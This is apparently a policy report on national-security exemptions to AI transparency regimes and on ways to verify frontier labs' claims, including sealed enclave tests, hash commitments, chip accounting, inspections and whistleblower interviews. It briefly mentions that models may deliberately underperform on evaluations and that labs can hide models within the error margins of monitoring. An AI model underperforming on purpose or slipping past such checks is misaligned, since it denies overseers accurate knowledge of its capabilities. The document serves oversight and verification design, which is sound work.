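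A lot depends on the word "exclusively". The Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its articles, explain what happens when a system has more than one use. In the text from the Council of the European Union, there are three situations:

- A system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes comes under the Act.
- A military system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for another purpose, such as policing, even temporarily. Whoever uses it that way must make it comply.
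- A civilian system that an army adopts, with or without changes, is exempt in its military use.

In the earlier example of three labs, the Act would cover institute B's model if B put it on the EU market, but it would not cover military lab C's more dangerous version.

The exemption also refers only to AI systems, while the Act's main duties for frontier labs concern general-purpose models, from which companies build systems. The recital on scientific research mentions both systems and models, but the recital on national security mentions only systems. A lawyer could argue from this difference that a lab must report even on a model it supplies only to an army. Another could reply that such a model never reaches the market, so the duty never arises.

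Developers and users first decide for themselves whether the AI Act's national security exemption covers them, because nobody has to apply for it. The European Commission and national authorities then oversee its use until a case reaches the EU's Court of Justice, according to Vogiatzoglou (2024) in *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The court has interpreted such exceptions narrowly. In a 2020 ruling involving La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, it limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. If a state imposes duties on private companies in a field covered by EU law, EU rules apply. Vogiatzoglou argues that article 2(3) of the Act may conflict with that ruling because it also exempts private companies.

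The court would also have to separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover. It has described a threat to national security as serious and present or foreseeable, unlike the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a developer could apply this distinction before selling a product. A surveillance system might begin as a response to a particular terrorist threat and remain in use for years afterwards.

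The AI Act does not require a developer to disclose anything about an exempt system, including its exempt status. EU data protection law may still apply, for example if the system uses personal data that internet companies collected, but that law does not require a lab to publish tests of dangerous capabilities.

The national security exemption is in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the exemption unchanged. In article 2, it replaced only paragraphs 2 and 7 and added paragraph 13.

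### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe convention on AI has a wider exemption than the AI Act. Under article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". An activity can be related to security and also serve other purposes, so a government could claim this exemption for a dual-use model that the AI Act would still cover. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the convention's explanatory report, it applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

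The exempt activities should still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. But article 3 does not assign anyone to check this, so in practice the state decides whether they do. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention altogether, without this condition.

Article 3(3) also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may matter more for a transparency standard than the security exemption, because labs should test for dangerous capabilities before they release a model. If a body copied the article, it could fail to receive the reports it most wanted, even if no government invoked national security.

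The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

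Signatories already have a duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose, but the conference of parties that would interpret the text and monitor its application cannot start work until the convention takes effect. Portfolio suggests that governments may be hesitating partly because the conference could develop common expectations over time, even though it would not be a court and could not impose penalties.

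The convention might not do much about security exemptions. The EU's proposal to conclude it, quoted by EU Monitor, describes national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU also declared on ratification that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so ratification would not give a company exempt under the Act a separate duty to report.

### Nuclear inspections in the United States and India

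The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons, a system known as safeguards. Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States has no obligation to accept inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. It signed an Additional Protocol in 1998 anyway, partly to show other countries that it would accept some of the burden, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

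The US agreement with the IAEA closely follows the agency's standard text but adds a national security exclusion. The United States can deny the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to associated places and information. The US government decides when to use the exclusion, and neither the IAEA nor any other country can overrule it. The United States must still declare its other nuclear activities and allow access to them. If inspectors need to visit a place near sensitive work, the government can admit them under restrictions.

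Such a broad exclusion does little damage in this case, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and the inspections are not meant to prove otherwise. But an AI body would request disclosure to learn about dangerous models, and the same clause would exempt some of the models it most needs to know about.

India's nuclear industry served both electricity and weapons. In 2005 India agreed with the United States to separate its civilian and military facilities in return for civilian nuclear trade. Under the plan its government presented to parliament in 2006, 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, would be under safeguards by 2014. The other eight and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium, would remain outside safeguards.

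The concession newly committed only eight of the 14 reactors to safeguards. Four were already under safeguards, and two more, which Russia was helping to build, were due to be. Even so, the share of India's reactor capacity under safeguards was to rise from 19% to 65%.

India chose which reactors to open to inspection. Its main test was whether inspections would harm national security, and it could exclude a reactor just for being in a complex of strategic importance, even if the reactor did no military work. India also kept the sole right to decide which future reactors were civilian. The IAEA could not review these choices.

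But India published the list of sites open to inspection, so other governments knew which power reactors were exempt. The IAEA could track nuclear material at the listed sites and notice if some was missing. India's safeguards agreement entered into force in 2009, and India put the last of the 14 reactors under safeguards in 2014, as planned.

Critics objected that a civilian reactor can help a weapons programme even if no material moves between them. India was short of domestic uranium, so buying foreign fuel for the listed reactors would let it keep more of its own for the unlisted ones and for weapons. A state could do much the same with AI by accepting foreign chips for its civilian labs and moving its existing chips to a military one. The exempt programme could then grow even if every report from the civilian labs was accurate.

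### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats secrets differently. A member that suspects another of breaking the rules can demand a short-notice visit called a challenge inspection, and the other state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop a request it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of all Council members agree within 12 hours.

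Once inspectors arrive, the state can protect its secrets through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that still let inspectors answer a defined question. Staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of visiting all of them. They can also limit chemical analysis to checking for particular banned substances or their traces, so that it doesn't reveal what else the site makes.

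In return, a state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. If it will not open a room, it might let one inspector look inside briefly or provide records showing what the room contains. It may not use secrecy to hide a breach. The inspectors report how much access they received, and the Executive Council considers whether the state complied.

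No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so this part of the system has never been tested in a real dispute. Inspectors have used managed access on routine visits, when site operators usually have less reason to resist.

The 1998 US law that implements the convention also lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such right, so a president who used the power against a valid challenge would probably put the United States in breach. No president is publicly known to have done so, but arms control specialists criticised the law because other countries could copy it.

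An observer-partner could promise other states access to its labs while keeping the power under domestic law to refuse it. Members would need to read the state's secrecy and inspection laws before accepting the promise, especially if the negotiated exemption looked narrow.

### China's audit papers

Of these cases, the dispute between the United States and China over company audits is the closest to a transparency promise by state-backed labs, because it concerned records rather than weapons and the Chinese state owned some of the companies.

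Companies that sell shares on American exchanges must publish audited accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect the audit firms. Its inspectors read the working papers in which auditors record what they checked and how they reached their conclusions.

Chinese rules issued in 2009 required auditors of overseas-listed companies to keep their audit papers in mainland China and to get official approval before sending them abroad. Foreign inspections in China were to rely mainly on Chinese regulators. China's 2020 securities law barred foreign regulators from directly collecting evidence there. In answer to the four questions, the exemption covered information, Chinese officials decided when it applied, American regulators could not challenge it, and investors got the accounts without any assurance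 that an outsider had examined the audit.

The two sides negotiated for years without solving the problem. Then Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed in April 2020 that employees had fabricated more than $300 million in sales. In December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. It also required affected companies to disclose how much of their stock governments owned and to name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards.

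The PCAOB formally declared in December 2021 that Chinese authorities were preventing it from inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The SEC began naming companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, and more than 200 faced possible removal from US exchanges. In April 2022 China proposed dropping the requirement that Chinese regulators lead the inspections.

On 12 August 2022, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, Sinopec's subsidiary Shanghai Petrochemical, the aluminium producer Chalco, and China Life Insurance. On 26 August, the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on inspections.

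Under the agreement, the PCAOB could choose the audits without consulting China, see the complete papers and interview the auditors. Inspectors could view certain personal data but not take it away. Between September and November, more than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, including audits of large state-owned companies and businesses in sensitive industries. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding.

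#### Why the five companies left

The companies said they were leaving New York because few of their shares traded there compared with Hong Kong and Shanghai, and because keeping the listing meant extra cost and paperwork. These commercial reasons are plausible, since the companies needed American investors less than a company such as Alibaba, which kept its New York listing. The threat of a trading ban also gave them a reason to leave in an orderly way, whatever their audit papers contained.

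The timing also suggests a wish to avoid disclosure. Five companies in different industries are unlikely to have made the same decision on the same day by chance, so the government probably coordinated the announcement. The *Financial Times* had reported in July that China was considering sorting its American-listed companies by the sensitivity of their data, and that the most secretive ones would delist. China's securities regulator denied studying such a plan. If the negotiators already expected a deal, removing these companies first would have made the deal easier for Beijing to accept.

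Leaving mainly protected audits of later years, though, and was not a reliable way to hide past ones. YJ Fischer, an SEC official, pointed out in May 2022 that the PCAOB inspects completed audits, so a company's departure does not by itself prevent inspectors from seeing its earlier papers. The inspectors also later examined audits of other state-owned companies.

Two state-owned airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, announced in January 2023 that they would also leave, citing commercial reasons. By then the PCAOB had obtained access and the immediate threat of a ban had passed. The airlines may have found the listing too expensive, or they may have objected to inspections now that these were really going to happen, but the public evidence doesn't show which. The five companies that left in August 2022 probably had little commercial reason to stay, and the coming inspections helped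 determine when they left.

An AI body would face the same problem whatever the motive. The threat of exclusion worked on China's government because many private companies needed American capital, but the companies with the closest ties to the state could manage without it. State-backed labs that do not need foreign customers could also withstand exclusion, so members would get good disclosures only from labs that were already relatively open.

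The case also suggests that a government may revise its first account of what it must keep secret. China kept its secrecy laws but let foreign inspectors see complete audit papers once refusal threatened companies it wanted to protect.

| Regime | What is exempt | Who decides | Review | What the state or company still owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military or security purposes | Developers and users at first, then authorities | EU Court of Justice | Nothing under the Act |
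| Council of Europe convention | Activities related to national security, and all national defence | The state | No dedicated body yet | Respect for international law in security activities |
| US Additional Protocol | Activities, places and information of direct security significance | The United States | None by the IAEA | Declarations and access elsewhere |
| India's separation plan | Reactors left off the civilian list | India | None by the IAEA | Safeguards at every listed reactor |
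| Chemical Weapons Convention | Sensitive parts of a site | The inspected state, in talks with inspectors | Executive Council | Another way to settle the inspectors' concern |
| Chinese audit rules before the 2022 agreement | Working papers held in China | Chinese authorities | None by US regulators | Published accounts |

### Why the line is harder to draw for AI

A power reactor stays in one place and inspectors can measure the fuel that goes in and comes out, but an AI model's weights are a computer file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in about 27 minutes. Copying leaves the original intact, so an inspector who visits the civilian lab afterwards will find nothing missing.

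A single copy of a model can also serve both civilian and military users. A model that finds flaws in a company's software can find them in an enemy's, and the two uses may differ only in what the user asks for. An exemption based on purpose would apply to some of the model's uses but not to others. The civilian lab should still report what the model can do, but other countries would learn from its report what the army can do with the model. A government could use this to argue for exempting the civilian report too.

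Companies often do both military and civilian work. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes several. The Spanish company Indra leads an EU-funded project worth €13.5 million to automate responses to cyber incidents on military networks. It also markets a system called IndraMind for both defence operations and modernising civilian infrastructure. The German company Hensoldt takes part in an €18 million project on military AI that has to work with little data. Hensoldt told Besliu that it had not deployed its military sensors or mission computers for civilian purposes. Neither company explained what stops data and tools from moving between its military and civilian work.

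This shows how much an outsider would need to know to apply a purpose-based exemption, though it isn't evidence that either company has broken a rule. The European Commission funds such projects but told Besliu that its defence fund does not track systems after the research and development stage, and no other EU institution has the authority to do so.

An exemption for an organisation is simpler to apply, since members can list the military labs, but a model can still pass from a civilian lab to a listed one, as B's did to C. An exemption for a place works badly if staff can run the model remotely. AI developers could keep separate military and civilian models. Vogiatzoglou suggests the AI Act may require this of some suppliers, but she thinks a system built only for security customers may not be profitable. A state-backed lab has less need to make a profit, so a government that wanted a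 separate secret model could pay for it.

### A directive on foreign users and an oral understanding

In June 2026 the US government tried to draw a security line around users. After concern about a reported way around the models' safeguards, it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

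The directive restricted access and did not exempt anyone from disclosure, but an exemption for military users would face the same difficulty. The legal distinction between citizens and foreigners was clear enough, but Anthropic had no way to apply it. If an exemption covered only a model's military use, the lab would need to identify and keep records of the armed forces' accounts. Otherwise it might withhold information about all uses, much as Anthropic shut out all users.

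Biometric Update reported that the directive also raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. A similar order could cut off foreign evaluators mid-test unless it exempted them. An agreement with an observer-partner would need to cover that possibility, and the United States would have to consider whether it could accept the same term for its own labs.

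Five months later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI. At a meeting in China in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2024 and affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House included this in its written account.

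The 2026 understanding would cover far more decisions than the nuclear one, but its requirements are much less clear. It could mean that a human chooses every target, or that a human approves a list of hundreds produced by a machine. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war were still lacking.

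The understanding has no published text, so nobody outside the two governments can apply the four questions to it. It names no one to interpret it and requires no disclosure. It is some evidence that the two leaders are willing to discuss military AI, which most AI agreements leave out, but very weak evidence that either government would let an outsider see how its armed forces use AI.

### The case for broad exemptions, and the reply

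Governments want broad exemptions for several reasons. The AI Act's recitals give two legal ones: national security remains the responsibility of each EU member state, and public international law suits weapons and the use of lethal force better than a market regulation does. The recitals also refer to the operational needs of security agencies. An agency that reported which networks its model could break into would warn the people who run them.

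Supporters also deny that exempt systems go unchecked. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that military systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Armies also have their own reasons to want weapons that work as expected. And a narrow exemption may keep important states out of an agreement. India would hardly have opened eight more reactors to inspectors if it had been required to open all of them.

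This last argument is the most persuasive for an observer-partner, because the arrangement is meant for states that would otherwise stay outside. But it supports exempting only certain secrets, and governments often ask for much more. The AI Act doesn't even require developers to disclose that they have relied on the exemption, although doing so would often reveal very little.

Military standards also serve a different purpose. They help an army decide whether a system is fit for its mission, while an AI body wants to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. The army may test for these dangers too, but other governments have no way to find out. If an exempt model causes an accident on foreign computers, its compliance with its owner's procurement rules will do little to reassure the affected country.

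Critics of the AI Act add that checks come too late if they start when a military system enters civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the system's makers collected the data and trained the model. Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups also fear governments will stretch "security" to cover matters such as border management. She cites the bad precedent of the Pegasus scandal, in which European governments invoked national security over the use of spyware.

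A narrower exemption could name the exempt labs in advance, like India's list. As under the chemical convention, a state that withheld a test result would have to answer the members' concern in some other way, and could not use the exemption to conceal a breach. A senior official would sign each use of the exemption, and a small group of reviewers with security clearance could examine disputed cases.

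The state could also report once a year how many exempt models it had and whether it had tested each for an agreed set of dangers. In the example of the three labs, the members would learn that at least one exempt model existed and that the state had tested it for cyberattacks, but not that C had adapted it from B's model or how well it performed.

Even a national total might reveal too much for some governments. If a state has only one military lab, the total conceals little about that lab, and a rival could learn something from a count that rose from one to four in a year. The state could instead report a range, such as "one to five", or delay the figure by a year. Either would protect the programme better, but a range could hide the increase completely, and by the time a delayed figure appeared, the lab might have replaced the model the report describes.

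## How to check a lab's claims without exposing its secrets

An observer-partner's government has reason to fear inspectors from rival states, who could learn a model's weights, how its developers trained it, or how the armed forces use it. The body's members already have reason to keep some documents from a rival. If an observer-partner's experts help with testing, they could also see the evaluators' secret test questions, and a lab that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect labs poorly and evaluators even worse.

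*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet been peer-reviewed, divides verification into checking that what a lab declares is true and follows the rules, and checking that the lab hasn't left anything out. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the body did worse, so careful testing of declared models is worth little if hiding another model is easy.

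Five methods can help:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed computing environment | The model, the test questions and the code | Agreed results and a signed record | The weights from the evaluators, the questions from the lab |
| Cryptographic commitment | A file or record | A short fingerprint | The contents, until the lab reveals them |
| Chip accounting | Chip lists, locations and power or traffic readings | The amount of computing that declared work does not explain | Most details of the work |
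| On-site inspection | Escorted inspectors with a defined question | An answer and a note of any limits on access | Whatever the site may cover or lock |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | What staff know | Evidence of a breach, or none | Subjects outside the agreed questions |

### Testing in a sealed computing environment

A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the hardware. The enclave uses this key to sign a fingerprint of its software, and outsiders can check the signature before they send in anything secret.

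In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first such test of a company's proprietary model against another organisation's secret questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

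1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power.
2. Both parties check the signed fingerprint of the software.
3. Each party uploads its encrypted files and code. It may hide parts of the code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out.
4. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
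5. The enclave runs the test and gives the result to one party or both, as they agreed.

The pilot did not fully complete the third step. Google's software included proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. Google, the company under test, therefore controlled part of the system meant to protect the evaluators from it. That may be good enough between willing partners, but rival governments would probably want a different host.

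Still, this was a big advance on a 2024 trial by the UK institute, Anthropic and the software nonprofit OpenMined, which used an old open model, GPT-2, and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the extra computing time. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts that extra time at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

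Model size is a harder limit. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips and several terabytes of memory. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current enclaves are generally not practical for models that large.

The result could also be wrong if the hardware is insecure. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind, counting both its own and AMD's. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, but a Chinese lab and an American evaluator may not trust chips from each other's countries. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. But this also creates more places where the secrets could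 leak.

The parties can limit what a result reveals by agreeing on a very small output. Ten pass-or-fail results contain at most 10 bits of information, so an evaluator could not use them to reconstruct the weights of a two-terabyte model, which contains 16 trillion bits. But even one bit may be a military secret if it shows that a model can break into a certain type of network.

### Commitments to records

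A cryptographic commitment lets a lab fix a record today and reveal it later. The lab puts the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. If a record is short enough to guess, such as "pass", the lab adds a long random number first:

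c = H(r, m)

Here m is the record, r is the random number, H is the hash function and c is the commitment that the lab publishes. When the lab later reveals m and r, a checker recalculates c. If the result matches the published value, the lab has not changed the record since publishing the commitment.

This doesn't show that the record was true. To test that, the checker can repeat a random sample of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust. Sampling is good at finding widespread falsification but poor at finding a single important lie. Suppose a lab commits to 1,000 records and the checker repeats 60 at random. If 50 of the records are false, the checker has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance falls to 6%.

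Repeating AI work exactly is also difficult, because chips can produce slightly different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order. At the May workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that deals with this problem. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid repeating the work, because they let a lab prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Producing these proofs has usually taken far longer than running the model, but researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years.

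Schnabl and colleagues combine commitments with an enclave. In their system, a signed statement in a public log links the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to one result. When someone later uses the model, another enclave checks that it has loaded the version whose fingerprint is in the log.

Their prototype tested a small Llama model on three sets of questions. It ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Google's pilot has since shown that an enclave can use a graphics chip, so this cost is no longer the main objection.

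The prototype's other limitation, which matters more for dangerous capabilities, is that Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into memory. A certificate for a compressed model could understate what the full model can do. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version, though other settings also differed, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

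### Counting chips and computing time

Enclaves and commitments only cover models that a lab admits to having. To look for undeclared models, a body can count AI chips and compare their capacity with the work the lab has declared. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

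The parties first have to agree on which chips to track and how much computing power is enough to matter, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. The basic calculation is then simple:

unexplained computing = number of chips × hours − declared use

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The lab accounts for 7 million, including idle time, which leaves 200,000 unexplained. If the measurements can be wrong by 5% of the total, the margin of error is 360,000 chip-hours, so the gap may just be measurement error. But a lab could also hide 500 chips running all month within that margin.

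The count could rule out a secret training run that needed thousands of chips for months. It would be much less useful for finding a modified copy of an existing model, because running a finished model takes relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore concludes that monitoring chip use would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

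*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how intrusive verification could become. Its draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty is meant to stop artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think could cause human extinction. Few governments would accept such monitoring just to support a transparency standard.

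Power meters could show how hard chips are working without reading the data they process. Other devices could record the traffic between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on this second approach to try to prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work. Recording traffic can reveal more than measuring power, so the lab would need assurance about who could read the recordings. Precise monitoring might also require a device for every chip, which Baker and colleagues say could mean making and installing millions of them.

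Simpler checks could be used sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspection as established and remote video inspection as relatively established. It rates short-notice requests to return chips, and audits of the capacity cloud companies provide, as novel.

### On-site inspection under managed access

Under managed access, the arrangement used at chemical sites, inspectors could count a lab's chips, check seals on equipment, or watch staff load a model for testing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it needs a lot of staff and cannot be continuous.

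Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could instead watch the lab's researchers run tests. The inspectors would need enough access to confirm that the researchers were testing the right model, and the lab would want to limit that access. Checking the model's fingerprint would help because a fingerprint identifies the model file without revealing its contents.

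For deeper tests, the two sides could build and guard a neutral data centre together. In Baker and colleagues' version, the evaluators supply and secure the computers, while the lab's side controls what information leaves the building. Evaluators could then train a model further to see whether new abilities appear. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors are less likely to see something unrelated to their work.

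*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, while AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. This is a strong objection to treating an inspection as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker one to inspections that only count chips or identify a file.

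### Interviews and protected whistleblowing

Building a large model takes many people, and some of them will know whether the lab's claims are true. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

One proposal is to let staff see some of the lab's declarations in confidence and meet the international body's representatives regularly in person. If everyone attends such meetings, attending one does not identify a whistleblower. A narrow list of agreed questions would limit what else staff might reveal. Scher and Thiergart go further, proposing interviews in neutral locations and guaranteed asylum for people who report a breach. A government that had committed its labs to transparency might still refuse to let their employees defect.

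The two surveys agree that these methods need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the methods could be ready in less than a year and expect them to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure of their effectiveness, which depends heavily on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Their caution seems right for a state-backed lab, where the government may be both the employer and the prosecutor. A small military team with security clearances may also have nobody willing to talk. Fifty interviews without a complaint are mild evidence of compliance, but a single specific complaint is a good reason for an inspection.

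### How much is ready

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They estimated that a reliable way to prove that a lab had trained, tested and released the same model would take one to four years to develop. Google's pilot demonstrated the secure testing part of this 21 months later, between organisations that wanted to cooperate. It did not test whether the method would withstand a determined government.

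The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks some things can be checked now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. But experts disagree widely about how feasible it is to build hardware checks that rival states could rely on. The optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimistic one was "total impossibility".

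The uncertainty may be partly because nobody knows whether existing chips can be made secure enough. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They favour separate monitoring devices partly because labs could add these to chips they already own. But these devices have unsolved problems too, so an AI body that wanted to start in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspections, interviews and small enclave tests.

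### Example: did the lab test the model it released?

Return to institute B, the fully state-funded lab in the earlier example. Suppose it claims that it ran ten agreed tests of dangerous capabilities on a model before releasing it. The body could check the claim like this:

1. The body and B agree on the ten tests, a limit for each and the exact settings. They also agree that only ten pass-or-fail results will leave the enclave. The evaluators keep their questions secret.
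2. B calculates a fingerprint of the finished model and the software that runs it, and enters the fingerprint in a public log.
3. A host that both sides accept starts an enclave, and both sides check its software.
4. B uploads the encrypted model and the evaluators upload their encrypted questions. The enclave calculates the model's fingerprint for itself and stops if it does not match the log.
5. The enclave runs the tests and signs a dated certificate, which links the fingerprints of the model and the questions to the ten results. It then deletes everything else.
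6. After the release, the body checks whether the released model has the same fingerprint.

UK AISI reported that small changes in method greatly affected results in earlier joint tests by AI safety institutes, so agreeing on the settings matters.

The last step is easy if B publishes the weights, since anyone can then calculate the fingerprint. If B releases a compressed version, its fingerprint will be different, so B would need to test that version too or compress the model inside an enclave that certifies the conversion.

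If B offers the model only as an online service, outsiders never receive the file. If the model is small enough, B could run the service in an enclave that confirms which model it has loaded. Otherwise, the evaluators could send similar questions to the service and compare the scores. They would need new questions, because B can read whatever arrives through its service.

Comparing scores is weaker evidence. Suppose the model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly in the enclave and the online service answers 55 of a similar 100. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

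√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The gap is also 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. The evaluators would need many more questions to tell two similar models apart. B would also have to let them see scores, which reveal more than a pass or fail result.

This procedure has to begin before the release. If B ran its tests a month earlier on its own computers and made no commitment, the body can repeat them but cannot show that B ran them when it said it did.

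#### What would remain unproven

The certificate covers one model, so it would not reveal the version of B's model that military lab C adapted. Chip accounting might not either, because adapting a model could take too little computing power to stand out. An interview or a leak would be more likely to reveal it, if anything did.

B might also have tested several versions and shown the body only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one company had tried 27 private versions on a public chatbot ranking and published the top scorer. The body could reduce this problem by logging every official test, including failures, but it would not see tests that B ran privately.

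A pass also doesn't prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The questions may be poor, the evaluators may not know how to bring out the ability, or the model may deliberately underperform, which Scher and Thiergart warn may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced AI. If B later gives the released model new tools, users may be able to do things with it that the evaluators never tested, even though its weights have not changed.

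### Who receives the findings

The enclave can send its results to whomever the parties choose, so the body needs a rule about who that is.

Letting **the secretariat alone** see a lab's confidential information would keep the number of readers small. The secretariat would tell governments only whether the lab had complied, and would refer apparent breaches to them. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA similarly refers such cases to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. They think an inspected state may trust a third party more than a rival's inspectors, but a new international office would take time to set up and would lack the large states' intelligence services. Those states may also refuse to rely on its judgement. In their draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect the United States and China to do their own checking as well.

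If only voting members could see the evidence, the governments that decide how to respond to a breach could examine it themselves. This is the worst rule for an observer-partner, because its rivals would learn what its labs' models can do while it learned nothing about theirs. It could not tell whether inspectors were stricter with its labs than with the members' labs, or whether a member's lab had a model that could threaten the observer-partner's networks. The members might answer that it knew the terms when it took the seat, but a government with valuable secrets could then decide that the seat was not worth having.

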